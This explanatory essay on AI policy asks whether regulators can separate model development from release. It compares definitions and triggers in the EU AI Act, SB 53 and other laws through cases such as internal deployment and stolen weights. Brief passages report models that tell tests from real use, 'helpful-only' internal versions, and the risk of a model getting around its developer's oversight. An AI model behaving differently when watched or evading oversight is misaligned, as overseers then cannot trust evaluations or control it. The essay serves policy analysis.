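# Whether regulating AI development can be separated from regulating the public release of models

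## How a model is made, used and released

Governments can try to limit harm from AI by regulating the development of models, their release, or both. Rules on development govern the work that creates a model or changes its abilities, such as limits on the size of a training run or requirements for a laboratory's computer security. Rules on release govern how people outside the company get the model, either over the internet or as a download. Some legislators want to keep dangerous products from the public without interfering in research. Others worry about what happens inside laboratories long before any product exists. Both groups tend to assume that a government can regulate one part and leave the other alone. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on how companies make and distribute models, which is a less orderly sequence than the terms "development" and "release" suggest.

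A model is a file of numbers, which developers call weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), an essay for legislators by a researcher who worked on an early version of today's training method, lists the first few weights of a well-known model as 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.0012. A short program multiplies the weights with numbers that represent the user's words to produce numbers that represent the next word of the answer. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and change it, while everyone else depends on a person or company that has it.

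### From random numbers to a public download

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, went through many stages before reaching the public and is a convenient example. The numbers for the early stages come from the K2 Team's model, because the team published its training records.

Development begins with pretraining, usually the largest training run. The weights start as random numbers. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. The K2 Team repeated this over 15.1 trillion tokens for its largest model, then over another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

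The usual measure of such a run is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token. The K2 Team's model uses about 23.6 billion of its weights for each token, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 23.6 billion weights × 15.1 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts.

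Only the developer holds the weights at this point. Some developers rent their computers, though, so the file may be stored in another company's building. Nobody is using the model for work yet. The developer can stop the run, delete the result, or go back to a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved earlier in training.

Post-training comes next and turns a text predictor into something useful. It includes fine-tuning, which starts from existing weights instead of random ones. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its model, each in a different field, then merged them in a few minutes and finished with fine-tuning on worked examples. All of its post-training took 13.3 days of running time.

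Howard wrote in 2024 that developers generally spent more than 99% of their computing time on the first, general-purpose stage. That figure is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the company's newest flagship model as its previous flagship with substantially more post-training compute.

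GLM-5.3 had no new pretraining. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company reused the base model of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and got every gain from post-training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and Z.ai wrote that this kind of ability had grown faster than it expected. GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run and modify. Z.ai's customers therefore already had a model from the same pretraining run when the company presented GLM-5.3, so "development, then release" does not describe either model's history very well.

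Developers test models throughout this process. The K2 Team used evaluations during training to choose later data and training stages, so a test result can be a reason to train further as well as a reason to release. Close to release, developers also test for dangerous abilities and check the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to keep a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. While a model stays with its developer, the developer can retrain or shelve it after a bad result. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which limits what a good result can prove.

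A company's own staff usually use a model before outsiders see it. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, do this for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, software engineering, producing training data and evaluating models among the uses. The internal version may differ from any version the public gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and points out that an in-house research system might run code on the company's servers or alter its live systems, which a chatbot offered to the public cannot do.

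While a model is used only internally, the company holds the only copy of the weights and can switch the model off. It is harder to remove what the model has already produced, such as code running in the company's systems or data used to train a successor. A company may also use a model internally for its whole life and never release it, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes.

Companies often give selected partners access to a model before anyone else outside the company. Z.ai let chosen security organisations use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while it kept the weights. With so few users, a company can identify each one, set terms and end their access, but partners will still know what they learned from using the model.

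Hosted public access lets outsiders use a model that stays on the company's own computers. They send requests through a website or an API, a connection that lets other software call the model. Z.ai opened its API on 19 August, five days after the launch, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, a Chinese business article from that month. Kwon and Casper describe this kind of access as tiered, metered and logged. The company can filter answers, close accounts, or restore an older version overnight. It cannot recall answers the model has already given, including any that a competitor has collected to train another model.

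Many companies stop there. Others publish the weights, the first step that the developer cannot reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that the developer can then no longer choose who gets access, watch what they do, or roll the model back. It adds that a company can open a closed model later but cannot do the reverse. Z.ai had acknowledged this about GLM-5.3 at the launch. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, later showed 410,074 downloads of it in a month, along with 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. If Z.ai finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected file, but each user decides whether to switch to it.

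GLM-5.3 is free to download, but it has 753 billion weights, and running a model of that size takes a server with several specialised chips. Moonshot AI followed a similar order that autumn, offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October and promising the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their publication the next day.

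### Where a law could attach

A legal duty to test a model, report on it or keep it from the public needs a trigger, which is the event that makes the duty apply. Every stage in GLM-5.3's history includes at least one event that could serve as a trigger.

| Event that could serve as a trigger | What exists by then | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A developer plans a training run above a set amount of compute | A design, data and reserved computers | Everything, including whether to train at all |
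| A run passes that amount | Partly trained weights, which thieves could copy | Whether to continue, all later training, all safeguards |
| A test finds a specified dangerous ability | Weights with that ability | Further training, safeguards, who may use the model |
| Staff begin to use the model in their work | A working system, perhaps with wide permissions | Its tasks and permissions, and whether outsiders ever get it |
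| The first outside partner gets access | A handful of known users | The terms, the number of partners, the access itself |
| The public gets hosted access | Many users, and answers in circulation | Filters, accounts, the version on offer |
| The developer publishes the weights | Copies that the developer does not control | Its own future versions |

The choice of trigger can matter more than the duty attached to it. If a law had counted only pretraining compute, GLM-5.3 would have triggered no new duty, because Z.ai did no new pretraining, even though the model's hacking ability jumped. A trigger tied to that ability could have applied during post-training, before any outsider had access. A trigger tied to outside use would have applied in mid-August, with the exact day depending on whether security partners count as outsiders. A trigger tied to publication of the weights would not have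 covered partner access or the API.

Rules triggered early leave the developer more room to change course, but they have to be applied with less evidence about the model. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do. Early rules are also harder to enforce. Anyone can see that a company has opened an API or published a file, but a regulator will usually learn of a training run or internal use only if the company or an employee reports it.

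### Three questions in one

Asking whether governments can regulate release separately from development runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether legislators can define where development ends and release begins clearly enough for a company to know which side of the line it is on. A statute could define release as the moment when anyone not on the company's payroll first runs the model, and a court could apply that. But if the statute also forbade the release of any model that can write working cyberattacks, a company that makes its money by selling access might remove security material from its training data so that it had a model it could sell. A rule about release would then have determined what the company trains, even though the definition works.

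That outcome belongs to a separate question, whether a government can control one stage without in effect controlling the other. The answer may be yes even where the law cannot define the boundary between the stages. For example, a trading firm might train models for its own use, pay for them out of its profits, and lend early versions to contractors, a subsidiary and a university group. No wording in the law settles whether those people are outsiders. But a ban on public access would leave the firm's training plans unchanged, because it never meant to sell the model to anyone.

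Another question is coverage, or whether controlling one stage can deal with the risks of both. Suppose a country has a release law that defines release soundly and has no effect on how companies train models. If a drug company there trained a powerful model that it would never release, and thieves copied the weights from its servers, the law would not address the theft. A government could instead try to cover both stages by licensing every large training run and refusing the licence wherever it expected a dangerous model. If its forecasts were good and nobody evaded the rule, no dangerous model would reach the public, because none would exist. Coverage would be complete, but the licensing office would also be deciding what companies could release.

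## What counts as release

Z.ai's partner access, public API and publication of the weights would each count as the release of GLM-5.3 under some definition now in use, so a legislator who wants to regulate release has to choose a definition.

### Handing over weights and running a system

In 2024, Howard noticed that SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor later vetoed, used "deploy" and "release" several times without defining either. He proposed a strict distinction in which releasing a model means making its weights and code available to someone else, free or for money, and deploying it means building and running a system that uses them, such as a chatbot or an API. By these definitions, ChatGPT is a deployment but not a release, because OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind it. Someone who downloads a released model and never uses it has not deployed it.

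A company deploys a model in this sense even when only its own staff use it in their work, and Howard saw no safety reason to treat internal use differently from a public service. Deployment can also begin during training, if developers connect an unfinished model to outside systems to test it. It can have layers, as when OpenAI offers a model through its API and another company builds a product on it.

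The distinction has a firm physical basis, since the file either has left the developer's possession or has not, but it works less well in borderline cases. A public download and a confidential licence to one hospital are both releases by Howard's definition. He reasoned that anyone can copy a list of numbers, so no technical barrier will keep weights with one recipient. Still, licensing weights to a hospital with a contract and a locked server room is much less risky than posting a public link. Read literally, the definition might also cover a laboratory that trains on rented computers, since it has put its weights on another company's machines.

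Most legislators and companies use "release" more broadly, for any step that lets outsiders use a model. A developer can keep a model internal, give access to partners or to account holders, or publish the weights. A fully open developer also publishes its training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work.

A single scale of release is convenient, but it combines how many people have access to a model with how much each of them can do with it, and these can vary independently. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives each of them very little power over the model, while a single partner that holds the weights can retrain it. Legislators who worry about the number of users will define release differently from those who worry about loss of control.

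### The triggers in current law

Two events trigger the European Union's AI Act. "Placing on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for the first time, for distribution or use in the Union, in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free of charge, and a single customer is enough. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, to a customer or for the supplier's own purposes.

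In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper found that the Act's two triggers, as of January 2026, applied differently to models and systems. The article that sets the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market, while own use appears only in the definition for systems. Under a recital, which is an explanatory passage before the binding articles, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Lawyers can argue about how far this applies to a laboratory's own tools, but it plainly covers a chatbot that the laboratory sells to Europeans.

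American states have settled on the word "deploy". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. This definition of "deploy" doesn't make Howard's distinction, since it covers both a company that opens an API and a company that publishes weights. It excludes access that a third party gets "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

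New York's RAISE Act has the same definition word for word because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the Act's original text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" to the exempt purposes. This addition probably covers a university group that studies the model itself, but not a drug company that uses the model to study proteins.

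California's law has applied since January 2026. The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's law takes effect on the same day. The wording may spread further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making companies adopt and publish safety frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

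In all three states, a developer must publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Nobody has to approve the report, so the company can open access to the model as soon as it publishes. The definition of "deploy" therefore affects when the public learns about a model, but not whether the company may offer it.

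The duty also seems to apply only once to each model. It covers new models and substantially modified versions of old ones, and the wording does not treat a new form of access as a new model. A company that opens an API with a proper report and publishes the model's weights a month later could reasonably conclude that it owes no second report, although publishing the weights, unlike opening the API, cannot be undone. The European trigger has a similar limit, because only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market.

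China's rules start to apply later in a model's life. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures would therefore probably not have applied to Z.ai's early work with security organisations, but would have applied once it opened its API on 19 August.

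Legislators have tried other definitions. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined "deploy" as using a foundation model or making it "foreseeably available" to third parties, so a company would have deployed a model as soon as its own staff used it. A federal bill from September 2025, which Kwon and Casper also discuss, defined the word as releasing a system or providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The sponsors evidently had public products in mind, but a model that customers reach through an API never leaves the developer's custody, so a company's lawyers would probably argue that it had not been deployed.

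Four cases that are hard to classify show how much depends on these choices. The table treats each law as if it had been in force at the time and had covered the company concerned.

| Definition | Mythos Preview before its announcement | A model that only a government has | Stolen weights | A model inside another company's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release (Howard) | No | Only if the agency gets the weights | No, until the thief passes them on | Only if the other company gets the weights |
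| Deployment (Howard) | Yes, from the first internal use | Yes, once anyone runs it | Yes, once the thief runs it | Yes |
| Placing on the market (EU) | Yes, if a customer in the Union had it | Usually, outside defence and national security | No | Yes |
| Deploy (California, New York, Illinois) | Only if early customers were not mainly testing it | Yes, unless the agency mainly tests or helps develop it | No | Yes, and the maker owes the report |
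| Service to the public (China) | No | No | Only if the thief serves the public | Yes, and the product company owes the duties |

### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to offer it to the public, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The dates complicate the way people often describe it, as a powerful model that a company used in secret for weeks.

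According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the announcement on 7 April, staff got the first early version six weeks earlier, on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reported on 26 March that a data leak had revealed the model's existence and that Anthropic had begun testing it with "early access customers". The public therefore knew about the model, and some outsiders were using it, twelve days before the announcement. Outside evaluators, including government organisations, also tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in the risk assessment it published on 7 April. From that date, a group of organisations that maintain important software could use the model, under terms that limited them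 to cybersecurity.

Under Howard's definitions, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview on 24 February but did not release it, because no partner needed the weights. The Illinois bill that counted a company's own use would also have applied from 24 February.

Under the definition in force in California, the date of deployment depends on how the early customers used the model. (This assumes that training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since Anthropic does not give a figure in its description of the training process.) Staff are not a third party, so their use of the model in the first weeks did not count as deployment, although SB 53 has separate duties on internal use. The outside evaluators fall under the exception for evaluation. If the customers were mainly testing the model for Anthropic, the company did not deploy it until 7 April, and it published its system card, which the law accepts as a report,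 on the day the report was due. If they were mainly using the model for their own work, Anthropic had deployed it by 26 March at the latest and owed a report by then.

A customer in an early-access programme usually both uses the model for its own work and helps the developer evaluate it. A bank might use a new model to check its software, find real flaws, and send the developer weekly comments. The bank's purpose is to fix its software and the developer's is to learn how the model behaves, and the statute does not specify whose purpose is primary. It also does not limit the number of testers or the length of a test. A company that wanted to postpone its report could describe a large commercial trial as an evaluation, and a regulator would need the contracts and usage records to show otherwise.

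Whether the European rules applied would have depended on where the customers were, not on how many there were. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so that subsidiary would answer to regulators there. This does not establish that any early customer was in the Union. China's measures would not have applied to a model with a few invited users, however powerful it was.

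Anthropic's own use of "release" also shifts. The company wrote that it had decided not to release the model for general availability, and a few pages later that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners". Both statements are accurate, which is a good reason for a statute that uses the word to define it.

### A model that only a government has

Suppose a company trains a model and gives only one public agency access to it. In Howard's terms, the company has released the model if the agency receives the weights, but has only deployed it if the agency sends requests to the company's computers.

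The American definitions refer to a "third party", which none of the three states defines. New York and Illinois do define a "person", as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental group. That definition limits who can be a frontier developer, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would owe no report. A company might argue that a third party must also be a person, which would rule out government agencies as recipients. That argument is weak, because legislators who wanted that result could have written "person" in the definition of "deploy", and they chose a different term.

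If an agency does count as a third party, whether the company must publish a report depends on why the agency has the model. The exception for evaluation covers a public testing institute that probes the model for dangerous abilities, but not an intelligence service that uses it to translate intercepted messages. In the second case, the company would have to publish a report on a model whose only customer is secret. The California Legislature softened this requirement without removing it. The company may redact the report to protect national security, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the risk summary could leave out much of what the service does with the model.

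A harder case is an agency that receives a model for testing and then keeps it for daily work. The company made the model available for an exempt purpose, and the purpose changed later without a new handover. If the company hosts the model, a regulator could plausibly argue that it makes the model available again each day it leaves access open. That argument is weaker if the agency holds the weights, because the company may have done nothing since sending them.

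Under the EU's AI Act, supplying a model commercially to a tax office counts as placing it on the market, even as a free trial. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model for the intelligence service could therefore fall outside the European rules and inside California's, even though Europe is usually considered the stricter regulator. China's measures apply in neither case, because an agency using a model internally is not the public.

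### Stolen weights

Theft puts the weights in the hands of people the developer did not choose, much as publication does, though fewer people may have the file at first. Hardly any of the definitions treat theft as a release, because to "deploy", to "supply" and to "place on the market" are all things a company does, and a company does none of them when an intruder copies its weights. The Illinois bill that uses the words "foreseeably available" comes closest. A prosecutor could argue that a developer that left its weights on a poorly protected server had made them foreseeably available, though it would be a stretch to say that the developer "made" them available at all.

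The American states partly address theft in other sections of their laws. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, if it "results in death or bodily injury". California allows 15 days for the report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require it within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

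Injury is a strange condition to place on the duty to report a stolen model. If a criminal group copies a frontier model on 1 March and nobody is physically harmed until June, the company probably does not have to report the incident until June, although a warning would have been most useful to officials in March. Financial harm counts on its own only if it reaches the billion dollars in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the thieves used the model to take $400 million from banks and nobody was injured, the company would not have to report the incident. Illinois and New York copied the condition from California, so a company with offices in all three states has no stronger duty in any of them.

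Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches even when they have not released the model, as Kwon and Casper explain, so European regulators may hear of these breaches sooner. But the code covers only models that already fall within the AI Act. A company might dispute that the Act covers a model that has never left the laboratory, and the answer would depend on the definition of "placing on the market".

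Whether a thief's own use of a stolen model counts as release depends on the definition. Howard's definition of deployment applies to whoever runs a system, so it covers a thief who runs the model. China's measures would apply if the thief opened a chatbot to the public there. The American definition would not, because the duty to report belongs to frontier developers, and a thief who runs somebody else's model has not trained one. This gap probably matters little, since a thief is unlikely to file transparency reports. A legislator who wanted theft to count could tie the trigger to the weights leaving the developer's control by any route, and require the developer to notify the government at once.

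### A model inside another company's product

Many people use AI models without knowing it, through a search box or customer-service window that another company built. If a laboratory sells a model to one software firm and offers it nowhere else, the public can use the model, but only in the form the firm chooses.

This is the easiest case under the American laws. The software firm is a third party, and its work is "combination with other software." The laboratory therefore deploys the model when the firm gets access for that purpose, possibly months before the product goes on sale. The firm itself has no duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that in New York, companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Heavy retraining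 of the model could change the firm's status.

The statutes do not settle whether another company in the developer's corporate group is a third party. They define an "affiliate" as a company under common control, but use the term mainly to add up revenue. If a phone maker owned the laboratory and planned to build its model into the next phone, the laboratory could argue that a handover within the group is not deployment. That argument would fail once the phones went on sale, because the buyers are certainly third parties and the model would be available to them for use. Until then, the phone maker's thousands of employees could work with the model without a public report.

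For the same product, the European rules cover both the laboratory and the software firm. The laboratory places its model on the market when it supplies it to the firm in the Union, and the firm places its own system on the market when it sells the finished product. Howard would call the product a deployment, and would say the model had also been released only if the firm received the weights to run on its own machines.

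Chinese regulators would look first to the software firm, because it offers the service to the public. The laboratory deals with one business customer, and it is doubtful that this alone counts as serving the public, even though the measures cover services provided through an API. California would thus require the report from the company that trained and tested the model, while China puts the duties on the company that deals with its users. The laboratory knows what the model can do but may not know who is using it. The software firm can see the users and close their accounts, but it has to rely on what the laboratory tells it about the model.

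## Use inside the company that made the model

Most definitions of release exclude a model that only its developer's own staff use. Such a model also fits badly into a division between development and release, because staff can already be using it to develop other models or improve the model itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company used it to make its data centres, chip designs and training runs more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

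### Testing and use

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper define internal use, or "internal deployment", as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it performs tasks and produces value. This excludes tools that engineers are still building and release to outsiders. Internal use can last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

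Testing and use differ in purpose. A researcher who gives a model a software bug with a known fix, to see whether the model finds it, is testing the model and can throw the answer away. If the bug is holding up next week's training run and the researcher wants it fixed, the researcher is using the model. The two requests would look much alike in the company's logs. The second request also shows how well the model performs, so the company can truthfully call it a test as well.

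Kwon and Casper accept that no clean line separates research from other internal use. A narrow research exemption would make ordinary experiments a compliance burden, while a broad one would let a company avoid the rules by describing its daily operations as research.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill. They found three gaps and traced them to product regulation, which assumes that a manufacturer finishes a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from what customers do with it.

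One gap is unclear scope. Some rules leave it unclear whether they apply to a company's use of its own model, and others cover that use in undefined terms. The problem differs between Europe and the United States, so the two are discussed separately below.

Another gap is that the rules call for assessments at particular moments, while an internal model can change every day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February its engineers fine-tune the model daily on the company's code, give it new tools and connect it to other models. By March it may have abilities it lacked in January, although no single change was large. Customers who build on a public model press the company to keep it stable, but nobody does so for an internal model. Staff can also adapt copies of the model to different jobs, so one assessment has to cover all of them.

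To keep up with changes to models, California and New York require a report every quarter, and the federal bill would require yearly updates to Congress. The European code instead requires a company that has signed it to reassess a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, after certain changes in training compute, the computing power spent on running the model, or the tools it can use. The company must update its report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". These requirements track changes in the model more closely than a fixed schedule does, but the company decides what is material. California and New York also let each company write its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures.

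The last gap is officials' lack of information about models used only internally. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Internal use produces no such evidence, apart from the occasional leak, such as the one that revealed Mythos Preview. Officials cannot demand documents about a powerful model until they know a company has one, and they may need those documents to find out. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights on request, but the department would first have to know which companies to ask.

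New York requires large developers to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. Officials can use this register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run. California has no register, but unlike New York's act, its law protects employees who report dangers. That protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be covered.

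Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. The comparison shows that secrecy and inspection can coexist. But regulators would still have to find the internal model, which is a file and so easier to hide than a reactor.

### Models that never reach the European market

The scope of the EU's AI Act began to matter in practice on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Six weeks later, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house. Andrš was responding to OpenAI's finding that an internal-only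 research model had the broadest confirmed role in that summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

Whether Andrš is right depends first on the difference between a system and a model. Article 3(11) of the Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". This wording fits a laboratory that gives its engineers in Dublin a coding assistant it built for them. Pistillo concludes that the Act can cover internal systems, and points out that the Act's definition of a system doesn't depend on who uses it.

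That conclusion has less practical effect than it might seem. The EU AI Act's requirements for systems depend mainly on what people use them for, such as hiring or border control, and the European Commission explains on its help-desk site that most other systems carry no requirements. A coding assistant would probably carry none. The demanding duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft, apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has this status if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For models, unlike systems, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market.

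The argument for covering unreleased models rests on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider puts a system built on it into service. There is an exemption for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. But models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

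Read together, these sentences would cover the most powerful internal models. A laboratory that gives its staff a coding agent has built its model into a system and put that system into service, and the exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates its formal guidelines, likewise says that a model its provider has built into a working system is exempt only if the use is purely internal, nobody's rights are affected, and the model has no systemic risk. Pistillo adds that if internal general-purpose models were exempt along with the systems built on them, the Act would apply to a company's weaker internal systems but not to its strongest.

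A company's lawyers would start from the articles, which are binding and apply to a model when its provider places it on the market. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo himself relies on that principle to discount a different recital that would widen the research exemption. The lawyers could also read "relevant obligations" as the obligations that apply to models already on the market. They could add that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose model.

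To get around this, Pistillo considers reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. Other European product rules give "commercial activity" a wide meaning, and the supply can be free. But he doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

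The Commission's later statements are more cautious than its early answers. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union. The list does not mention systemic risk in connection with internal use. The help-desk site has the same test but introduces it with "at least if", which leaves open whether other internal use is covered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

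Even the narrower test could cover a model that helps to build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Such a company would struggle to argue that the model isn't essential to what it sells. It could reply that customers receive the finished product and never use the model that helped build it, and that its engineers could write the code themselves, though more slowly. That reply gets weaker as staff hand more of their work to the model.

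#### The research exclusions

The Act has two different exclusions for research. One, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development that take place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. This covers the company's work to develop a model, but does not clearly cover its staff using the model in their own work. Once staff rely on a system, the company has arguably put it into service, which would end the exclusion.

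Article 2(6) does concern work done by the model itself. It excludes systems and models that the company built specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". Under Recital 25, any other system used for research remains subject to the Act. Pistillo infers that the exclusion is narrow and does not cover research aimed at a product. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats product research separately. By this analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result, but not a model that speeds up the training of commercial models.

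The analogy has weaknesses, some of which Pistillo raises. Scientific research can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider, so scale is a poor guide to whether a project is research. A laboratory could also cite in its favour the EU's data protection rules, which describe scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also hard to determine in advance. A model might devise a new learning method as pure science, and the company might build its next product on that method a year later.

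#### How much is really in dispute

The disagreement covers fewer models than the legal arguments suggest, because the Commission defines a model broadly. Under its guidelines, everything a provider makes from one large pretraining run is the same model, whatever the versions are called, and the model's lifecycle begins when that run starts. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing its risks throughout the lifecycle. If a laboratory already sells one version in Europe, a stronger version from the same run that it keeps for its staff is part of a model already on the market. On this reading, Z.ai's unreleased early versions of GLM-5.3 were part of the same model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could download.

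The Commission considers that some duties begin during development if the provider plans to put the model on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the provider can usually work out before training starts.

The remaining dispute is about models from new pretraining runs that a company uses internally and does not intend to offer in Europe. There may be few such models, but they could include the most capable ones. A company can also say that it has no plans to release a model and later change its mind, and officials would have difficulty proving that it had always planned the release.

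Coverage would not necessarily give officials much information either. According to Kwon and Casper, the code of practice requires a detailed report on a model when the company places it on the market, so for purely internal models regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the integration rule, since a model that counts as placed on the market ought to need the detailed report too. It is also unclear which incidents companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

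### Internal use in American law

California and New York settled the legal status of internal use by statute, while the EU left it to interpretation. Neither state counts internal use as deployment, but both impose separate duties on large frontier developers for such use, in nearly identical wording.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments as part of any "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". Every quarter it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use. If it reports a critical safety incident, it must note whether internal use was involved.

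Neither statute defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours the model runs, the systems it can reach, or how far the company depends on its work. These measures can conflict. If two thousand employees use a model to tidy their emails, it has many users but little power over anything important. Ten researchers who let the same model run experiments day and night are using it in a way that is much closer to the risk of lost control that the legislators had in mind. A company that went by the number of users would review its assessments because of the emails but not the experiments.

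The word "extensive" appears to limit only the duty to review assessments before a decision, although Kwon and Casper treat extensive use as the threshold for the obligations the states impose. The other clauses they quote, on the framework, quarterly summaries and incidents, refer to internal use without that word. A company could therefore have to include a model in its next summary even if only ten researchers use it. The ambiguity of "extensive" still matters, because the review is the only one of these duties that comes before wider use. The others require the company to describe its general approach or inform the state afterwards.

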